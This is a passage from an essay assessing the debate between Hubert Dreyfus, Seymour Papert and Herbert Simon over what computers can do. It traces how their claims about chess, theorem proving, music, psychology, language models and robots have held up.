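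Papert rejected the defence that the sentence merely stated a fact. He asked whether Dreyfus would have written it had he known that a strong program was about to appear, and whether, if a digital computer behaved intelligently tomorrow, Dreyfus would say that his denial had been true when he made it. This criticism is unfair as applied to the sentence alone, but the paper also forecast that "significant developments" in chess and other complex formal activities would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. Papert asked whether Mac Hack was a significant development. If it was, the forecast had failed within about a year. If it was not, because it could not beat masters, then Dreyfus's "boundary" lay above the play of most people, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves.

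That is a better argument than the game itself, which shows only that a 1967 program could beat a beginner. Dreyfus's general claim about relevance did not depend on his own skill at chess, and the result did not support Simon's prediction of a world champion. It did weaken Dreyfus's use of chess as evidence that digital computers were close to their limit. In 1972 he wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have "reached a point of saturation" and had lost all its tournament games in the past two years, as one would expect of a digital computer. Chess programs kept improving after that. Dreyfus also wrote that his criticism had embarrassed researchers into producing a competent program, but Greenblatt said he decided to write one because of the bad analysis he saw at Stanford.

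### Papert on algorithms, numbers and ping-pong

Papert's memo is an unfinished draft, marked "not for distribution", with appendices on infinity, chess and brains still "to come". Its tone is very angry. Papert calls Dreyfus irresponsible and incompetent, and compares his conclusions to those of a maiden aunt who at least gives her honest reasons. At a RAND meeting in November 1966, he had protested "vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good". Dreyfus still thanked Papert in his 1972 book, as one of several readers without whose help the book would have been easier to read "but also easier to dismiss".

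Papert's main charge is that Dreyfus commits what Papert calls the "unthinkable fallacy". Dreyfus shows that one method fails, or that he cannot imagine a method, and concludes that none exists. One example is his argument that any full definition of "danger" in chess must be circular. Papert replied that programmers define things in terms of themselves every day. The factorial of a number n is 1 if n is 0, and otherwise n times the factorial of n − 1. To find the factorial of 3, a program needs the factorial of 2, which requires that of 1, which requires that of 0, where it stops. Two unknowns can also depend on each other without causing a problem. If x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, neither equation is enough to find x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1.

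Papert's reply removes the logical objection but does not give a good definition of danger. The factorial example works because each step brings the program closer to a case it can solve directly, whereas a chess program has to stop its search somewhere.

Elsewhere Papert used real programs to rebut Dreyfus's claims about what machines could not do. One claim concerned the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the lines point by point would "simply perceive the lines as equal", but according to Papert, some programs erred in the same direction as people. Dreyfus had also said that a machine could not see a drawing of a transparent cube first one way round and then the other. Papert answered that a program by Adolfo Guzman, which sorted the lines of a drawing into separate solid objects, could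 easily be made to do so. Both are good counterexamples to Dreyfus's claims, though neither shows that machines see as people do.

Papert's complaint about quantities is even harder to answer. Dreyfus had explained the success of checkers programs by saying that in checkers one can explore "all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Huston Smith, another philosopher at MIT, repeated this as a fact about what machines could do. Papert calculated that with only five legal moves at each turn, looking twenty moves ahead means examining 5^20 sequences, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined a million sequences a second would need about three years to choose one move. With seven legal moves at each turn, which Papert thought a more realistic average, it would need about 2,500 years.

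Dreyfus may have meant only that a checkers program can sometimes follow a line of play for twenty moves, when most of the moves are forced. But that happens in chess too, so the arithmetic doesn't support his sharp distinction between checkers, which a machine could supposedly work through, and chess, which it could not. No machine of the time could work through either game. How well a program plays either one depends on the computer's speed and on how well the programmers choose what to search. Dreyfus hardly considered what a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do, and Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

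Dreyfus began the argument about ping-pong with an article in the *Review of Metaphysics* in September 1967. He observed that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block, that a more flexible arm would need longer calculations, and that a ping-pong player must finish calculating before the ball arrives. He concluded that the outlook was "not very promising".

Papert replied that the delay came mainly from the robot's electronic eye. The researchers had chosen a slow kind because it was easy to reprogram, and they had cut the time by a factor of ten while the article was in press. The same robot had already been programmed to catch a ball, a visually simple object. Papert thought Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty had nothing to contribute to the routine engineering question of whether an arm can reach a ball in time. He added that he had started the ping-pong story as a joke, and that people kept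 associating it with the robot project despite many disclaimers.

Papert is plainly right about the speed of the arm. Dreyfus mistook an accident of one experiment for a limit of the whole approach, and Papert noticed with some pleasure that this was a failure of essence/accident discrimination.

Papert's criticism of the stagnation thesis is also strong. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early papers, so he was likely to find early successes and little after them. The first chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of errors, and their defeats were weak evidence of the limits of digital computers. Dreyfus partly answered this criticism in 1972 by adding a chapter on work from 1962 to 1967.

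#### What Papert left unanswered

Dreyfus used the example of a racehorse allergic to goldenrod to raise the problem of relevance. Papert answered, fairly, that people miss such facts too and that Dreyfus was holding machines to a superhuman standard. But this does not explain how people so often notice what matters without checking everything else they know. Papert left the question of whether the relevant facts are really infinite to an appendix on infinity, one of several still to come.

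Papert's examples don't show how a program could work out what is relevant. He mocked Dreyfus for supposing that a computer must read a long list from beginning to end, when a telephone directory in alphabetical order lets anyone find a number quickly. But a person using a directory already knows which name to look up, whereas the bettor doesn't know that he should look up goldenrod. Papert also cited Daniel Bobrow's program for algebra problems written in English, which coped with ambiguity because it treated every story as a description of a relationship between quantities. Bobrow had decided in advance what was relevant.

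Papert thought that intelligence comes from having a lot of knowledge and ways of operating on it, and that programs therefore failed because they lacked knowledge, not because they were computers. He could reasonably say that Dreyfus had not shown otherwise. But a machine with more knowledge also has more to choose from, and in 1968 Papert had no general method for choosing.

### The charges against Simon

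Dreyfus accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of having "kept silent" while their chess program was losing. He wrote that Simon then published an article in October 1962 that made it seem as if the chess prediction had nearly come true. According to Dreyfus, the article announced a program that played "highly creative" endgames.

Papert said the article did no such thing. It described experiments in which people followed a set of rules for finding combinations that lead to checkmate, and Simon called the rules a "program" by analogy. The positions came from the middle of the game, not the end. Dreyfus complained that Simon mentioned but did not emphasise that the rules depended on continual checks, but Papert counted four mentions of this in the article. Four months later, in February 1963, Newell, Shaw and Simon published an article in which they called their own and other chess programs mediocre.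 Dreyfus accused them of hiding how badly programs played, then four pages later quoted this article as evidence of it.

Dreyfus repeated the accusation in 1972 with better evidence for part of it. In a note to the book, he pointed out that the summary of the 1962 article omits the restriction to forced checkmates and attributes successful play in general to "a highly selective, heuristic 'program'". The summary does overgeneralise from a narrow experiment, but that is not concealment, and the 1963 article is hard to reconcile with the charge that Simon was hiding his difficulties. However, the 1963 article appeared more than two years after the program's last recorded defeat, and Papert does not explain the delay.

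The other charge concerned the prediction about a mathematical theorem. Dreyfus accused unnamed people of "deliberate confusions", citing Ashby's praise for Gelernter's program and its proof of the *pons asinorum*, a theorem about isosceles triangles. According to Papert, no program had found that proof. In 1956 Marvin Minsky proposed some rules for proving theorems in geometry and worked through them by hand. Following them, he compared the triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. If AB and AC are equal, the two triangles match, so the angle at B must equal the angle at C. As people retold the story, Minsky's rules became a program and then a computer that had invented a proof. Gelernter's papers do not mention the theorem.

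So Ashby had exaggerated more than Dreyfus realised, even writing that the proof settled "forever" whether a machine could produce something new. But Ashby did not write programs or speak for those who did, so his mistake is not evidence against Simon. Papert also caught Dreyfus cutting quotations. Norbert Wiener had said that chess programs could match the textbook moves into the middle game, but warned in the next sentence that they would "commit absurdities" when they went wrong. Dreyfus left out the warning in the 1960s and again in 1972.

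### Simon on intuition

Dreyfus's book drew few replies from researchers when it came out in 1972, apart from some critical reviews, according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. Simon's most substantial reply to the idea of zeroing in came from experiments he published in 1973 with the psychologist William Chase. The experiments built on work by Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master.

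Chase and Simon tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to set it up from memory on an empty board. With about 25 pieces in the position, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the experimenters put the pieces on random squares, all the players made many errors and the master's advantage disappeared, according to Dr. Dobb's.

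The master remembered real positions well because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and could remember each group as one item, not because his memory was better in general. Chase and Simon used the players' timing to look for these groups, which they called chunks. Players put down several related pieces in quick succession, then paused, usually for more than two seconds, before the next group. Chase and Simon estimated that a master has learned roughly 50,000 such patterns.

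Simon drew a general account of intuition from this. A pattern on the board is a cue that reminds the player of what he has learned about similar positions, including which moves are worth considering. In 1992 he wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, the player who suddenly notices an undefended rook is remembering one of the many similar positions he has seen, and has not searched the whole board, even unconsciously. The account also implies that a program with enough stored patterns could do the same.

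This is a much better answer than Simon had in 1962, when his article attributed successful play to selective heuristics "rather than on prodigies of memory and insight". By 1973 he attributed much of chess skill to memory, though only memory for chess. He had also accepted Dreyfus's observation from the protocol that an expert sees what matters before calculating, and had proposed a mechanism for it. But the experiments tested only one player at each level, and remembering where pieces stood is not the same as choosing a good move. The experiments also leave open how the brain stores the patterns. Chess has only six kinds of piece on 64 squares, so a stock of patterns that works there may be no help in deciding whether a jockey's quarrel matters.

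Dreyfus accepted that experts respond to familiar situations, but disputed that they do it by applying rules to stored descriptions. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) sets out an account of skill that he owed to his brother Stuart. Beginners at chess follow rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as how much material each side has. With experience they start to see larger aspects of a position, such as a weak king's side, then choose goals and judge what bears on them. Eventually they see at once where a position is heading. For a grandmaster, the right response "just pops into his or her head". Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the beginner's rules were still at work below consciousness. He compared them to the training wheels a child needs when learning to ride a bicycle, since nobody supposes that an adult still rides on invisible ones.

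The analogy shows that experts could have stopped using the rules they learned with, but it doesn't show that they have, and how expertise feels cannot settle the question. Newell and Simon replied to such critics that their own main evidence was negative, "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligent activity could work. The Dreyfus brothers at first suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of whole situations and match new ones against them, without breaking either down into features. Dreyfus later admitted that this was "somewhat vague and implausible" and that nobody had found anything like holograms in the brain. By 1992 he had a better candidate in artificial neural networks, which ran on digital computers and learned from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections, without needing a programmer to supply rules or stored cases.

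## How the claims of both sides stand now

None of Simon's four predictions had come true by November 1967, when his ten-year deadline passed. Computers have since fulfilled the ones about chess and mathematics, and arguably the one about music. The one about psychology still looks wrong.

### Chess

According to Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match on 11 May 1997. The win came almost thirty years after Simon's deadline. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second and a human player's as two.

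It is less clear whether Simon was also right about how a computer would do it. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives two opposite accounts of the win. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, credited "brute calculating ability". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge. They pointed out that IBM had doubled the machine's speed since Kasparov beat it in their first match, in 1996. Deep Blue followed only four or five moves at each turn on average, so doubling its speed let it look at most half a turn further ahead. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a marked change in its play. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from a large store of openings, better scoring of positions, and an ability to value a piece differently depending on the pawns around it.

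That is a good argument about why Deep Blue played better in 1997 than in 1996, but it doesn't explain why the machine was near Kasparov's level at all. The low figure of four or five moves a turn is also largely due to a technique called alpha-beta pruning. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. At best this cuts the number of positions to its square root, which reduces 30 moves a turn to about 5.5. Unlike a heuristic, the technique never discards a move that could change the result. Simon and Munakata estimated that a human player examines at most 1,000 branches before a move, while Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes. They conceded that IBM had not meant Deep Blue to imitate a person.

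Deep Blue gives Simon's theory of heuristics only modest support. It also counts against Dreyfus, who had been as sure as Simon that brute-force search would not be enough.

Later chess programs play more the way both men thought people play. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and used a neural network to pick out the moves worth examining. It searched about 80,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a conventional program that searched about 70 million. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network that looked no moves ahead and still played fast games at grandmaster level against people online. Its training depended on search, because it learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching. But during play it did something very like what Dreyfus called zeroing in, and did it on a digital computer. This supports Simon's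 idea that recognition can replace most of the search.

The day after Kasparov's defeat, Dreyfus appeared on television with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had said from the beginning that computers could in principle play at world-champion level. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked this against the RAND paper. There Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, but he also listed chess among the "uncomputable games", meaning uncomputable in practice. His answer on television was accurate but left out this second claim, which had proved wrong.

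Martin and Williams think Dreyfus went wrong by overlooking an option. He had considered tracing the whole search tree, finding a mathematical shortcut, and pruning the tree with heuristics. Deep Blue also stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that had worked in them, which let it draw on expert skill that nobody had put into rules. This reading is ingenious but probably makes too much of the stored games, since AlphaZero used no human games. Dreyfus's mistake may have been simpler. He did not expect that a fast enough machine could play superbly after searching a tiny fraction of the tree.

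### Theorems

October 1996 is the best date for the second prediction coming true. That month EQP, a program written by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, which says that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The question had been open since the 1930s, and the successful search took about eight days. The program found the proof itself, but Herbert Robbins had posed the problem, Steve Winker had shown that proving a simpler equation would settle it, and McCune chose the program's search strategy.

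Whether that theorem was "important" is debatable, but two results from November 2026 leave no such doubt. In one, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones on most random inputs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. People had stated the conjecture, built the system and set it the problem. Experts have since gone through the proof and understood it, according to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

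On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

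Simon had predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem, and in all three cases a person had guessed the theorem first. This is a small reservation, since a mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would get full credit even though Riemann proposed it.

### Music

Simon's third prediction depends on critics' judgment, so there is no clear date for its fulfillment. The strongest early evidence for it is the work of David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who began writing programs to compose music in 1981. His Experiments in Musical Intelligence took pieces by one composer, cut them into short fragments, and recombined these according to patterns it found in the originals. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard one piece by Bach and two in his style, one by the program and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there.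 Most listeners thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who took part in such tests, said he was troubled by how good the program's imitations of Chopin were. He had argued in 1979 that a program would need something like a life of its own before it could write such music. But fooling an audience with a pastiche is easier than earning a critic's respect for new work, and the fragments came from Bach. AI systems can now produce whole songs, with vocals, from a short description. In November 2025, a song credited to an AI act, Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads, which takes only a few thousand sales. Reviewers have mostly treated such songs as a curiosity or a threat. The prediction came true in about 1997 if the judgment of musicians and scholars is enough, but it is still open if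 broad critical acclaim is required.

### Psychology

Simon's prediction that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs has not come true, although some do. Newell spent his last decade on Soar, a program meant as a single theory of cognition, and John Anderson's ACT-R predicts how long people take to do tasks and what mistakes they make. But most theories in social, clinical and developmental psychology are still statements in ordinary language, which Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin criticized in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science* (2021).

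Simon predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about programs. Psychologists do talk about storing, retrieving and processing information, a vocabulary they took partly from computers. But even if every theory that uses this vocabulary counts, "most theories" is too strong.

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than most of the specialised theories they compared it with. But Newell, Shaw and Simon also wanted a theory to explain how people reach their choices, which Centaur probably does not do.

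### Simon's verdict on himself

In his 1998 exchange with Rapaport, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again and added, "Some people never seem to learn."

Simon could later point to Deep Blue's chess victory, the computer proof of the Robbins conjecture and the Bach-style music of David Cope's program, all within two years of each other. He had picked hard tasks that many people thought were beyond machines, and computers did most of them. But he had predicted that this would take ten years, and it took about forty. His forecast was therefore not "highly successful", though it was much closer to the truth than that of the people who said never. His reasoning was also only partly right, since he had extrapolated from the heuristic programs of 1957, while the machines that succeeded mostly relied on enormous computing power,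 learning, or both.

Simon's wider forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years had plainly failed by 1985. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) said that AI had not even begun to fulfil it. Machines still cannot do all office work, and they are further from doing all manual work, such as plumbing. The research group Epoch AI has been giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%.

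This is the work of one small organisation, and 82% is a high score to count as a failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the same model "almost" a general intelligence, or a "jagged" one, meaning far better at some things than at others. That description fits Simon's 1957 claim, which was about the range of problems machines could handle, better than his 1965 forecast. The range is now close to that of the human mind, although reliability across it is not. Simon's "visible future" took nearly seventy years to arrive.

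### Where Dreyfus was right

For about twenty years after Dreyfus's book came out, events mostly supported him. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of the field by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote his finding that most researchers confessed to "a pronounced feeling of disappointment". Lighthill blamed what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine the items in a program's store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself. This agrees with the stagnation thesis but not entirely with Dreyfus's reason for it. Simon had hoped heuristics would control this exponential growth, and faster computers can offset it somewhat.

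The difficulty of programming common sense fits Dreyfus's reasons better. In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) gives an example from Charniak's attempt to program a computer to understand children's stories. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". A four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is the old one. A programmer might add a rule that people do not want two of the same thing. But the rule fails for dollar bills and marbles, and an exception for marbles fails for a child who already has too many.

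In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project, which tried to solve the problem by writing down by hand the millions of everyday facts that people take for granted. He gave it a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus objected in 1992 that the more facts such a program had, the longer it would take to find the relevant one, whereas people find relevant things more easily the more they know. He expected this approach to be over by the end of the century. Cyc continued into the next century, but it never learned freely from books, which was Lenat's own test. The Dreyfus brothers also predicted that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent machines, would fail. The Japanese government closed it in 1992 after it had achieved little.

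In a history of the field that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, Newell conceded that the published answers to Dreyfus had "simply not engaged" his central objection, that nobody can break the context of human action into separate elements. Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules and facts was right, and he made it earlier than almost anyone.

### What he wrote about neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. In 1988 they defended Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, against Minsky and Papert, whose 1969 book had helped end the funding for neural network research. But they wrote that neural networks "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail".

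Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do. A network has to treat new cases as it treated old ones of the same type, but any two things are alike in countless ways, and only some of them matter. In 1992 Dreyfus told of an army network that was trained to spot tanks among trees but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. Nobody has found a good source for the story, but networks do make mistakes of this kind. A designer can prevent some of them by restricting what the network is able to learn, but then the common sense comes from the designer. The brothers thought that to generalise as people do, a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, as well as human needs, emotions and a body that can be hurt.

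In the 1992 introduction, Dreyfus extended the doubt to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He called it "a small step in the right direction". But to learn which features matter in which situations, a program would have to keep statistics on an exponentially growing number of combinations. He thought substantial progress toward such brain-inspired AI "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

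### Language models

In 1965 Dreyfus listed translating ordinary language, guessing riddles and recognising varied patterns among the tasks that digital computers could not manage. Computers now do all three. Vision models identify objects in photographs taken from almost any angle, and language models translate between dozens of languages and can usually both guess a riddle and explain it. These models make mistakes, but they can translate a letter even if the user doesn't know how its sentences fit into human life.

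A language model breaks text into short pieces and turns each into a long list of numbers. It then adjusts each list based on the others, so that "pen" gets different numbers beside a toy box than beside an inkwell. It uses the adjusted lists to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. During training, a procedure compares these probabilities with what actually came next in an enormous body of text, and slightly changes billions of connection strengths to make the right answer more likely, without anyone writing rules about particular subjects such as kites.

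Pronouns give a fairly direct test of common sense. Lenat had used the example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" is the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it", "it" would be the window. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, named after Terry Winograd. Vid Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that by 2019 several programs built on language models scored above 90%. They also doubt that the test measured common sense as well as its designers had hoped, because a program can answer some of the questions by using which words tend to occur together.

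Dreyfus's defenders reply that none of this counts against him, because he was attacking AI built on rules. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) presents his 1992 book as an argument about the limits of rule-based systems. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* goes further and credits him with helping to construct the philosophical foundations of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This defense has considerable merit. Machines that handle ordinary language came from a method he thought more promising, not from the methods he attacked. In large language models, context determines the meaning of a word much as he said it does for people.

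But this defence of Dreyfus leaves out much of what he wrote. The RAND paper's conclusions were about digital computers, which language models run on. In the 1992 introduction he discussed at length networks that learn, and wrongly expected them to stall over generalisation unless they became much more like people. A trained model is also formalizable in the plainest sense, because its program and connection strengths specify exactly what it will calculate, even though no person could have written those numbers down or can read them. Dreyfus could fairly reply that they are not rules about kites or toy boxes, but that defends only his account of how people think, not his forecast about machines.

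Some of Dreyfus's admirers defend him by arguing that machines still lack understanding. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, concluded in 2024 that newer systems had come closer to disproving Dreyfus but had not done so completely, because they display common sense or moral reasoning in an "almost imposter-type way", without understanding. They may be right, but Dreyfus began in 1965 by complaining that philosophers argued about consciousness and ignored what machines could do, and this defence returns to the philosophers' question. It also relies on a stronger claim than he made. So do Stager and Martinez, who write in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* that he said computers would "never" do what makes human intelligence human, however powerful they became. Martin and Williams seem closer to the truth. They expect that he would have enjoyed listing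 ChatGPT's failures but would also have had to revise his argument, because the model draws on know-how that people have left in their writing without ever stating it as rules.

### Bodies and robots

That know-how bears on Dreyfus's claim about the body. His 1992 dispute with Lenat was partly about Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Lenat's side took this to show that a mind could get common sense from words alone. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings, an imagination, and a body that moved about in the world, and that she may have needed all of these to learn from the books. That was a reasonable answer about Madeleine, but a language model trained only on text has none of these and can still identify which kite goes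 back to the shop. The people who wrote the text had bodies, so common sense may still depend on bodies, but evidently the machine does not need one of its own.

Robots test whether a digital computer can control a body skilfully. Dreyfus's 1967 doubts about ping-pong have held up poorly. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported on a robot arm that played table tennis against 29 people it had not played before. It won 13 of the matches, beating all the beginners and just over half of the intermediate players but losing to every advanced player. It had trouble with very fast balls and with backspin. It had learned most of its strokes in simulation, through the trial-and-error method that Dreyfus had called a small step.

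Driving was one of the Dreyfus brothers' favourite examples of a skill that people master by ceasing to rely on rules. In 1992, Hubert Dreyfus noted that the American Defense Department had spent five years and $500 million on a group of projects that included a self-steering truck, without getting close to any of its goals. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though on streets the company has mapped in advance. Household robots remain far clumsier than people at folding laundry or clearing a kitchen they have never seen. Physical skill is the part of Dreyfus's case where machines still lag furthest behind people, but the gap is one of degree rather than the barrier he expected.
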